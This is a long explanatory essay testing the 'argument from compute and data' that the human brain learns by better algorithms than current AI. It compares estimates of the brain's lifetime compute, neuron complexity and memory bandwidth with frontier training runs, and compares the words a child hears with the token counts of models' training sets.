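# Does the brain have much better algorithms than current AI? How to test the argument from compute and data

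## The argument and its terms

The argument from compute and data concerns whether the human brain learns by better algorithms than current artificial intelligence (AI). It rests on two quantities that can be estimated for both people and AI systems. Compute is the amount of calculation used in learning, and researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on two numbers. Data is the material a learner learns from. On common estimates, a human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) between birth and age 30, and a person hears and reads a few hundred million words while growing up. Developers have trained frontier models, the most capable current AI models, with several hundred times as much compute and on about 100,000 times as much text. These models are still not better than people at everything.

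The compute figure, 1e15 FLOP per second for 30 years, comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. For text, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, counts about 200 million tokens for a person from birth to adulthood. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Patel puts the training text of frontier models between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 20 trillion, a model would train on 100,000 times as many tokens as a person receives, and the top of his range brings the ratio close to a million.

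### The two versions

The first version of the argument has this form:

1. A brain performs about 1e24 FLOP by age 30, and a person takes in a few hundred million words.
2. Developers have given frontier models more of both.
3. If AI got as much ability as the brain does from the same compute and data (a supposition known as algorithmic parity), a model with more of both would be superhuman, meaning better than people at everything.
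4. Frontier models are not superhuman.
5. So parity does not hold, and the brain's algorithms are better.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Two of the premises are weaker than they look. The claim about parity assumes that words are a fair measure of what a person learns from, although people also see, hear and touch things. The claim that frontier models are not superhuman is true of current models, but the next one could make it false.

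For the second version, imagine handing a brain's resources to an AI laboratory:

1. A brain has 100 trillion or more synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), performs about 1e24 FLOP by age 30, and takes in a lifetime of sights and sounds along with the words.
2. Current methods, applied to an artificial network with that size, compute and input, would produce a superhuman system.
3. At algorithmic parity, the brain would therefore be superhuman as well.
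4. People are not superhuman.
5. So either parity does not hold, or one of the estimates behind the first two premises is wrong.

People are not superhuman, by definition, so the argument depends on its prediction about current methods. Nobody has trained the kind of network this prediction describes, so only extrapolation from existing networks can support it.

Under the first version of the argument, the brain does more with its resources than AI does. Under the second, if the estimates hold, AI methods would do more with the brain's resources than the brain does. Both can't be right if "better" refers to a single resource, as in more ability per FLOP, but they can be if the brain uses one resource more efficiently than AI and another less efficiently. Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which would mean the brain has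 about 20 times as many connections as they have parameters. A learner that needed a hundred-thousandth of the text but 20 times the connections could be ahead of AI on data and behind it on size.

For that reason, a claim that the brain has an algorithmic advantage, meaning more ability from the same compute and data, is incomplete until the person making it says which of the two is held fixed. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* makes finer distinctions, separating energy, space, speed, circuits, learning from data, and the suitability of the learned software to the tasks that matter. A brain can be more efficient than an AI system in some of these ways and less efficient in others.

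In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the essayist Gwern asks why artificial networks need several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more data than people, and also why they are "so intelligent, and yet so small". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 0.1 trillion parameters by Gwern's round figure, against perhaps 100 trillion in the brain. If GPT-3 nonetheless holds about a thousandth of what a brain holds, and each synapse is worth many parameters, then brains waste most of their capacity. If it holds far less than a thousandth, the question is what all the missing abilities are.

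### Training, running, parameters and synapses

A neural network is a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in it that training sets, starting from random values. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to the next token, measures the error, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The loss is the average error, so a lower loss means better prediction. Joseph Carlsmith's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (Open Philanthropy) describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand.

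Text prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers then have the model attempt tasks whose answers a program can check, and train it further on the successful attempts. Patel notes that a student may work a textbook problem once or twice, while this training can take hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

Running a model means using it once training has set the parameters. Training and running take very different amounts of compute, and people who compare brains with computers can easily compare the running compute of one with the training compute of the other. A brain's 1e15 FLOP per second is running compute. Multiplying it by the roughly one billion seconds in thirty years gives lifetime compute, the figure to compare with the compute used to train a model. Cotra told Filan that forecasters of the 1990s, including Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, had looked mainly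 at running compute. They expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, at some point between 2010 and 2030, and in her view they underrated the work of finding the right program for it to run.

Even lifetime compute may be too low a figure for some comparisons. According to one comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a single lifetime is the right count for skills that nearly everyone acquires, such as recognising objects in photographs, but it is too low for rare skills. If only one person in a hundred can learn to paint as well as an image generator, producing one such painter takes many brains' worth of learning, most of it unsuccessful. This counts somewhat against the first version, since "better than people at everything" usually means better than the best people in each field, and nobody becomes the best in every field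 in a single lifetime.

Parameters can be compared with synapses because they have similar roles. A synapse passes a signal from one nerve cell to another, its strength affects how much the second cell responds, and experience changes that strength. A parameter likewise weights a signal between two units of a network. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, but warns that this number is much less certain than the number of nerve cells.

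One synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter. In an exchange under *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, the post's author conceded that the equivalence fails where a network uses the same parameter for several connections. A critic thought the brain effectively has fewer than 100 trillion parameters, because many synapses hardly learn and stay near their random starting values. The author replied that language-model parameters also start out random, and saw no reason why the brain would train its synapses less well. Gwern argues that counting one parameter per synapse gives too low a number, since many neuroscientific results suggest that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. These doubts mostly affect the second version of the argument, which uses the brain's size as a premise, while the first does not mention size.

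### Three meanings of "algorithm"

"The brain has better algorithms" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

An algorithm can be a learning rule, which determines how each connection should change after an error. AI developers use backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. Nobody knows which rule the brain uses. Gwern observes that researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since Donald Hebb's in 1949, and that all of them have done worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. Gwern also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said of GPT-4 in 2023, "So maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us." The record of proposed rules counts against the idea that the brain has a better one, but these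 rules are guesses, and the brain's real rule may not be among them.

The word can also mean the network's architecture, which is how its units are connected and whether signals can loop back. Most language models use the transformer, a 2017 design that Gwern says was still a relevant baseline seven years later. The brain's equivalent is the arrangement of cell types and wiring that a person is born with.

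In the widest sense, an algorithm is the whole training recipe, which includes the learning rule and the design as well as the choice and order of the data, the size of the network, the speed of learning and which errors the network learns from. Patel suggests that evolution gave people good settings of this kind, while the connections still have to form within a lifetime. He cites the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's view that the choice of errors to learn from mattered most. Gwern proposes that brains are enormous networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied and heavily filtered data, which makes them perform poorly until late in training and generalise well afterwards. Gwern labels the idea "unlikely". If it were true, engineers could copy the brain's advantage without discovering a new learning rule, and the conclusion of the first version would be far less dramatic than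 it sounds.

### Where the argument came from

Cotra introduced lifetime compute to AI forecasting in her *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in 2020. She wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, a system with an effect on the world as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She used several biological "anchors", the smallest of which was the lifetime anchor, the amount of computation a brain performs on its way to adulthood. This anchor is based on the idea that programmers might write down what she called, speaking to Filan, "the baby's development algorithm" and let it learn the rest.

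Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the total weight, according to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. She put 65% on three anchors that took the brain's size and extrapolated from the training needs of existing networks, with central values between about 1e32 and 1e37 FLOP. She doubted the lifetime anchor partly because AI models had always taken longer than people to learn a task, and partly because of the price. At 2019 rates, 1e24 FLOP cost about $10 million, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used about 1e23. If so little computation were enough, many companies could have afforded it, and one of them would already have built the system. She thought it very unlikely that transformative AI could be built for a million dollars and nobody had done it, but at $30 billion she no longer counted its absence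 as evidence.

Cotra also multiplied the lifetime compute figure by about 1,000, partly because human artifacts tend to be less efficient than natural ones, as cameras are in many respects less efficient than eyes. That raised it from 1e24 to 1e27, and a further correction for the absence of systems trained with less compute raised it to about 1e28. The multiplier is in effect a guess that the brain is 1,000 times as compute-efficient as AI. Today's largest training runs use several hundred times lifetime compute and are now approaching 1e27, so under Cotra's adjusted anchor it would not be surprising that they have not produced a superhuman system.

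Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to each of these points in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He asked what would follow if human intelligence came from a learning algorithm that was fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand, and that nobody had yet discovered. The low price of 1e24 FLOP would then prove nothing, because nobody could run the algorithm yet, and the training needs of existing networks would be no guide either. Byrnes also thought the multiplier counted the same inefficiency twice. By his figures, simulating a brain on existing chips would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a real brain uses 20 watts, so the FLOP estimate already includes a large penalty for human engineering.

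He expected the right multiplier to be well below one, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm would implement it directly instead of imitating the cells. His example is a circuit of about 30 nerve cells that sends a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer can produce the same rhythm with one line of code containing a sine function.

The reply refutes the inference from price, which works only for methods that developers already have, but it does not show that the brain has a better algorithm. Byrnes started by assuming that it does, said he did not exactly believe his assumptions, and offered no evidence for them.

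*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* seems to be the earliest explicit statement of the first version's conclusion. Its author says Byrnes's essay helped prompt the post. According to the post, neural networks are so inefficient with data that no amount of scaling will make them outdo people in every domain (robotics aside), and the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm that gains more from additional data. The post deliberately leaves out some of the technical reasoning. When a reader asked how confident the author was in these claims, the answer was "at least 10%". Patel, who is more confident, concludes from the gap in data that people are on a different scaling curve, meaning that their skill grows with experience at a rate current models could not match by getting bigger.

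In 2021 the compute half of the first version was still hypothetical, because training GPT-3 had taken only about 1e23 FLOP. By 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP (mentioned in a footnote in Epoch AI's guide), more than the usual estimate of lifetime compute.

Algorithms have also changed since then. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute a model needs for a given level of performance. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, based largely on one study of image classifiers, but later data suggested a gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve roughly 700-fold in six years, which is most of her thousandfold multiplier. The rate is an estimate and may not apply to every skill, but any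 figure for the brain's lead should still specify the date of the AI algorithms being compared.

The second version has no comparably clear first statement. *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* discusses one forerunner, Cannell's remark that the brain is too large for the data a person meets in a lifetime. Chinchilla was a 2022 DeepMind study that produced a scaling law, a fitted formula for a model's loss given its number of parameters and amount of training data. The formula can be used to find the best balance between the two for a fixed compute budget, and by that standard the brain has too many connections and too little data. A participant in the same discussion called it bizarre to use a formula fitted to language models for people. Cannell's remark is also weaker than the second version, since a network can be badly balanced and still be superhuman. Gwern's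 puzzle about small networks that seem "too good" is closer, but Gwern leaves it as a puzzle and does not calculate what a brain-sized network would achieve.

### The order of the checks

The first step in testing the argument is to estimate the brain's compute, because both versions use that number and an error of a factor of a thousand could overturn either. The second is to estimate how much data a person learns from, including what arrives through the eyes and ears. Together, these estimates let us predict what current methods would achieve with a brain's resources, which decides the second version. The first version needs a separate check of whether current AI is below human level, and at which tasks. If a gap remains, it may come from sample efficiency, from what evolution supplies before birth, or from the brain's use of many different algorithms at once. It makes sense to estimate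 the size of any remaining advantage only after weighing those explanations.

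## Estimating the brain's compute

Cotra drew on the work of her colleague Joseph Carlsmith for her figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

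The 1e24 FLOP budget is an amount of computation that would probably be enough to do what a brain does in 30 years. It is not a count of operations inside the brain, which does not work by FLOP. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to study is made of steel. The planner can work out a number of bricks that should be enough, but can't learn from the steel bridge how few would do, and there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

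The two versions of the argument are robust to different errors in this estimate. If the true requirement is lower, frontier models have had an even larger surplus of compute, which strengthens the first version. A lower requirement weakens the second version, because current methods would achieve less with a smaller budget.

### Counting spikes

Nerve cells, or neurons, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, and at each synapse it raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. When a cell's voltage passes a threshold, it fires its own spike. Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model these events. He leaves out most of the chemistry inside cells because it can affect a person's behaviour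 only by changing the signals between cells.

The calculation for spikes arriving at synapses multiplies three numbers. The low and high values below are Carlsmith's, and the middle column is the geometric midpoint of each range.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 3e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
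| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e15 | 1e17 |

AI Impacts' synapse count is close to the middle column. The firing rates are low because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 study by Lennie, who calculated from the energy supply of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) that its neurons average about 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Some of the experts he consulted used 10, which would raise the top of the range to 1e18.

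One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which a program adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. The allowance of 100 leaves room for complications. Real synapses often release no chemical signal when a spike arrives. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one published model uses 40 FLOP for that.

A computer would also have to work out when each of the roughly 100 billion neurons fires. This could take as much compute as simulating the synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, because a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse receives one spike a second or fewer. Checking every 10 milliseconds whether each neuron has crossed a threshold takes 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many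 known firing patterns takes about 1e15. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about 1e17, but Carlsmith thinks they include more detail than the brain's tasks require. The estimates for firing cover the same range as those for synapses, so adding the two hardly changes the total.

The estimate also has to include learning. Carlsmith collected compute estimates for several candidate learning rules. Hebbian rules need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP for each change to a synapse. Backpropagation roughly doubles the compute a network needs without learning, and several experts favoured a similar factor. New synapses grow too slowly to add much. If the brain's learning needs about as much compute as these rules, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is enough for both running the brain and learning.

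None of these estimates is close to a measurement. Neuroscientists cannot yet record everything that arrives at a single neuron in a living animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith does not think a shortage of FLOP/s is the main obstacle, so the failure is better evidence of gaps in our knowledge than of how much compute a brain uses.

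### Estimates from function, energy and communication

Another approach, the functional method, takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up the compute needed for that job to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 1e9 calculations per second would reproduce the detection of edges and movement by the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina also does other things, such as adapting to different lighting and anticipating motion. Deep neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina need roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure then gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain, and the networks give 1e16 to 1e20. This range is so wide that the retina constrains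 the answer very little. The high figures may also reflect design choices in the networks that nobody has shown to be necessary.

Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for vision. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, and the classifier would need 1e10 FLOP/s to do the same. Carlsmith supposes that fully matching people would take 100 times as much computation, or 1e12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and he supposes that 1% of its capacity goes to this kind of recognition, which makes 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 1e12 FLOP/s by that share gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he calls the two suppositions "very made-up", and other choices give results between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s.

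Landauer's principle gives an upper limit on the brain's compute. It states that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7e21 bits per second, so it could perform at most 7e21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 1e21 if each erased eight. The limit isn't strict, because a brain could in principle compute while erasing very few bits, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the real requirement is far below it.

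The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain does this no better than a V100, a graphics chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as a step through a network, and estimated the brain's compute at 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s based on how supercomputers' speed at such steps relates to their FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

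Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed.

### Lifetime compute and the largest training runs

Over 30 years, the mechanistic range gives a lifetime compute of 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, with the usual figure of 1e24 in the centre.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5e26, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. That is 500 times the central estimate of lifetime compute and five times the top of the mechanistic range. The other methods give a more mixed picture:

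| Method | Brain, FLOP/s | Lifetime compute, FLOP | Grok 4 against the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 | 5 times as much |
| Retina, edges and movement only | 1e12 to 1e15 | 1e21 to 1e24 | 500 times as much |
| Retina, neural networks | 1e16 to 1e20 | 1e25 to 1e29 | 200 times less |
| Visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 | 1e22 to 3e26 | 1.7 times as much |
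| Communication, Christiano | up to 1e14 | up to 1e23 | 5,000 times as much |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 1e16 to 3e17 | 1e25 to 3e26 | 1.7 times as much |
| Energy limit | up to 7e21 | up to 7e30 | 14,000 times less |

Grok 4's training compute would equal a brain's lifetime compute if the brain needed 5e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's probabilities put the chance that it needs more than that below one half, but don't narrow it further. So the first version's claim that AI has already had more compute than a brain is probably right, though someone who gives weight to the retina networks can still reject it.

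Newer models have probably used more. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but its data leave out some of the best closed models because too little about them is public to make an estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running models, but not the size of any single training run. For individual closed models there are only outsiders' guesses. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for a model it identifies as probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If the guess is right, the model used 13 times the compute at the top of the mechanistic range.

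The largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made. Part of the compute Grok 4 used beyond a brain's may therefore have improved it very little. Dividing Grok 4's 5e26 by the brain's 1e24 and calling the result the brain's advantage would count xAI's inefficiency as a merit of the brain.

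### The running cost of a word

The comparison reverses for the compute needed to run each system. A person in conversation speaks about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, so a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s uses 4e14 FLOP per spoken word. Reading at 240 words a minute takes 2.5e14 FLOP per word. A language model needs about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, one to multiply and one to add. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only a small part of the network.

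The developers of closed models don't publish these numbers either. In *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, one participant guesses from the memory of the chips involved that Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters in total. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* assumes that a model of this generation uses about an eighth of its parameters for each token. Such a model would need 2.5e12 FLOP per token, or 3.3e12 per word, about 120 times less than the brain uses to speak a word. If all 10 trillion parameters were active, the model would still use 15 times less than the brain. With an eighth of them active, the model and the brain would use about the same compute per word only if the brain runs at 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

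The comparison is slightly unfair to the brain, since a person who is talking also sees, keeps their balance and decides what to say next. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, allows for this by assuming that only a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts. He puts the whole cortex at 1e14 FLOP/s and takes a thought to last 0.3 seconds, which gives 3e12 FLOP per thought. He compares this with 3e11 FLOP for a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 and concludes that GPT-3 gets ten times as much thinking from each FLOP. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the forward pass alone takes roughly 3e11 FLOP. Both passes together take about 1e12, which reduces the model's advantage to a factor of three. Equating one pass with one thought is also very loose, as Byrnes admits.

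Current models can also match a speaking brain's computation per word by reasoning at length before they answer. At 2.5e12 FLOP per token, a model would need to generate 160 tokens for every word of its final answer.

A brain can use more compute per word than an AI and still need less in total, because it learns from far fewer words. Patel counts 200 million tokens in a childhood, so 1e24 FLOP comes to 5e15 per token. A training run of 5e26 FLOP on 20 trillion tokens would use 2.5e13 per token, 200 times less. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes doesn't have a good explanation for the difference.

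### How much a single neuron computes

All these comparisons would change if neurons were much more complicated than Carlsmith assumes. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) presents evidence that they are. In work first published in 2021, Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network of 5 to 8 layers.

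Working from an earlier version of the study, Carlsmith calculated that a seven-layer network would need about 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or about 2e21 FLOP/s for a brain of 100 billion neurons. Lifetime compute would then be 2e30 FLOP, 4,000 times what xAI used for Grok 4. Frontier models would have had far less compute than a brain, so the second premise of the first version of the argument would be false.

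Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which affect how a neuron combines signals that arrive close together. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could predict the neuron's output.

There are several reasons to doubt that a brain needs 2e21 FLOP/s. The researchers describe the size of their network as an upper limit, because a more thorough search might find a smaller one that works. They also required it to predict the cell's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, and the brain may not need that much precision. In a 2003 study by Poirazi and colleagues, a network with only two layers explained 94% of the variation in the output of another detailed model neuron. A system that is hard to predict also may not be doing useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do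 what a supercomputer does even though forecasting it requires one.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a more general argument from the shape of neurons. A neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its signals, form a tree, and each branch can process its own inputs before passing the result on. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and the threshold-like step after the additions takes ten. Without separate branches, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOP per update. With ten branches of 100 inputs each, it needs 1,120. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so on these assumptions the branches can multiply the compute by 11 at most. The argument's weakness is that it compares compute per update, while Carlsmith's lowest estimates count only the compute for spikes. If a simulation had to recompute every branch each millisecond,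 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise those estimates by a similar factor.

Byrnes's point that a program can do a circuit's job without imitating its cells applies here too. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or much more slowly by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. His best example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A programmer trying to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, while rougher programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. A similar biological example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think that electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do in a few operations.

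Byrnes therefore thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, and would then divide the total by about 100 to remove the compute needed to imitate neurons. He acknowledges that he has no justification for the factor of 100. He treats 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

His examples are good evidence that imitating a mechanism can take far more compute than doing its job, which is the main reason not to take 2e21 as the brain's requirement. They don't show how large the difference is for the brain. The people who built replacements for the calculator and the console knew what those machines were for, but nobody knows what most circuits in the cortex are computing. The study proposes a test that would help, which is to teach a real cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical a neuron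 could learn it. If one did, much higher estimates of the brain's compute would become credible.

### Memory and bandwidth

FLOP/s may also be the wrong resource to count. A processor can only work on numbers it has fetched from memory, and Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory is large and fast enough. He acknowledges that memory is often the real constraint in brain modelling. Izhikevich, for example, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths for one of his brain simulations, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

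Cannell makes this objection in a passage that Byrnes quotes. A 2022 graphics chip could perform up to 1e15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes per second from its main memory, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In the brain the ratio is close to 1 to 1, because a synapse both stores a value and applies it. Between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. If each synapse's strength takes one byte, a computer would need the memory bandwidth of 10 to 1,000 such chips to fetch the strengths those spikes use. Cannell thinks training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of its memory requirements rather than its compute requirements.

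Byrnes replies that the brain contains far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mostly stores the same things as a 2022 language model, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to about 1e10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold at most about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and a chip with a bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second could read it all 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The chip could read that much only 10 times a second, and the information would no longer fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for a gaming PC.

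The reply depends on the guess about language, which assumes that a tenth of the cortex needs no more capacity than a language model's compressed knowledge would take up. People could need much more to reach their level of skill. Byrnes also concedes that spare capacity may help with learning, because it lets a learner keep track of many hypotheses, most of which turn out to be false.

Hardware analysts have the same concern about AI systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that compares chips for running models by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. For the first version of the argument, this means that a model can have 500 times a brain's compute and still lack the brain's trillions of stored values that are all available at once. That would be an advantage of the brain's hardware, but the argument's conclusion is about its algorithms.

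### Common errors

Comparing the brain's running compute with a model's training compute can greatly exaggerate the gap between them. Grok 4's training compute of 5e26 FLOP is 500 billion times what the brain does in one second, if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s. But 30 years is about a billion seconds, so it is only about 500 times what the brain does in that time. Running and training compute can differ just as much for an artificial network. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 1e19 to train. People make the same mistake with energy when they compare the brain's 20 watts with the electricity used to train a model. The matching figure is the brain's consumption over 30 years, roughly 5,000 kilowatt-hours.

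Energy is a poor measure of computation. A more efficient chip can run the same program with the same number of FLOP on half the power, so low power use is not evidence of a better algorithm. Much of the brain's energy also goes to things other than computing. Lennie estimates that 28% of the energy the cortex uses goes to maintaining the voltage of neurons at rest, and spikes use energy to carry signals along fibres from one place to another. Converting the brain's 20 watts into FLOP/s with Landauer's principle gives a physical ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s, not an estimate of what the brain does. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the compute needed to run a human-level AI was 3e17 FLOP/s. Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high number in the comments there, and it relied on Landauer's limit.

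Estimates can also easily count the inefficiency of the brain's cells twice, as Byrnes thought Cotra's multiplier did. A figure of 1e15 FLOP/s already includes the compute needed to imitate slow, noisy cells. Byrnes's discount removes that compute. With the full factor of 100, the brain's lifetime compute falls from 1e24 to 1e22 FLOP, so Grok 4 has had 50,000 times as much compute as a brain instead of 500 times. Someone who accepts the discount can't also argue that the brain's algorithm must be even better because it runs on slow, noisy cells, since the discount already accounts for them.

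## Estimating the data a person learns from

Both versions of the argument also need an estimate of how much data a person learns from, which depends mostly on what counts as data. A developer can count the tokens in a model's training set, but a child has no training set and hears words while also seeing, touching and moving around. Models have had about 100,000 times as much data as a person if we count only words, but less than a person if we count the signals leaving the eyes.

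A higher estimate of the data a person learns from weakens the first version of the argument, because AI may then not have had more data than a brain. It strengthens the second version, because current methods would have more to learn from if given a brain's input.

### Words

The best evidence on how many words children hear comes from day-long recordings. In one study, 329 children in the Denver area, aged 2 to 48 months, wore small recorders, and software estimated how many words adults spoke near them. The average was about 12,300 words in a 12-hour day, or 4.5 million a year and about 80 million by age 18 if the rate stays the same. This count includes speech the child overheard but excludes television and other children's speech. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard about 14,800 words a day, and those whose mothers had not finished high school heard about 11,400.

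*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives an upper bound of a million words a month, or roughly 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years could reach 400 million. The lower bound, for children who hear little speech, is 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by age 20. The Denver average, about 370,000 a month, lies between the two. Frank points out that children near the lower bound can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so a tenfold difference in words does not determine whether a person can reason about something new.

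In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gets a figure of 200 million tokens by assuming that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. The difference from Patel's figure is too small to matter here.

Developers of open models often publish the size of their training sets. A post on the forum LessWrong, written partly against Byrnes's view of the brain's algorithms, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are 74,000 to 200,000 times Patel's 200 million. Frank's bounds for a 20-year-old would put the ratio between 28,000 and a million. Frank found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude in 2023, but the largest training set in his comparison was 3.6 trillion tokens, less than a tenth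 of Llama 4 Scout's.

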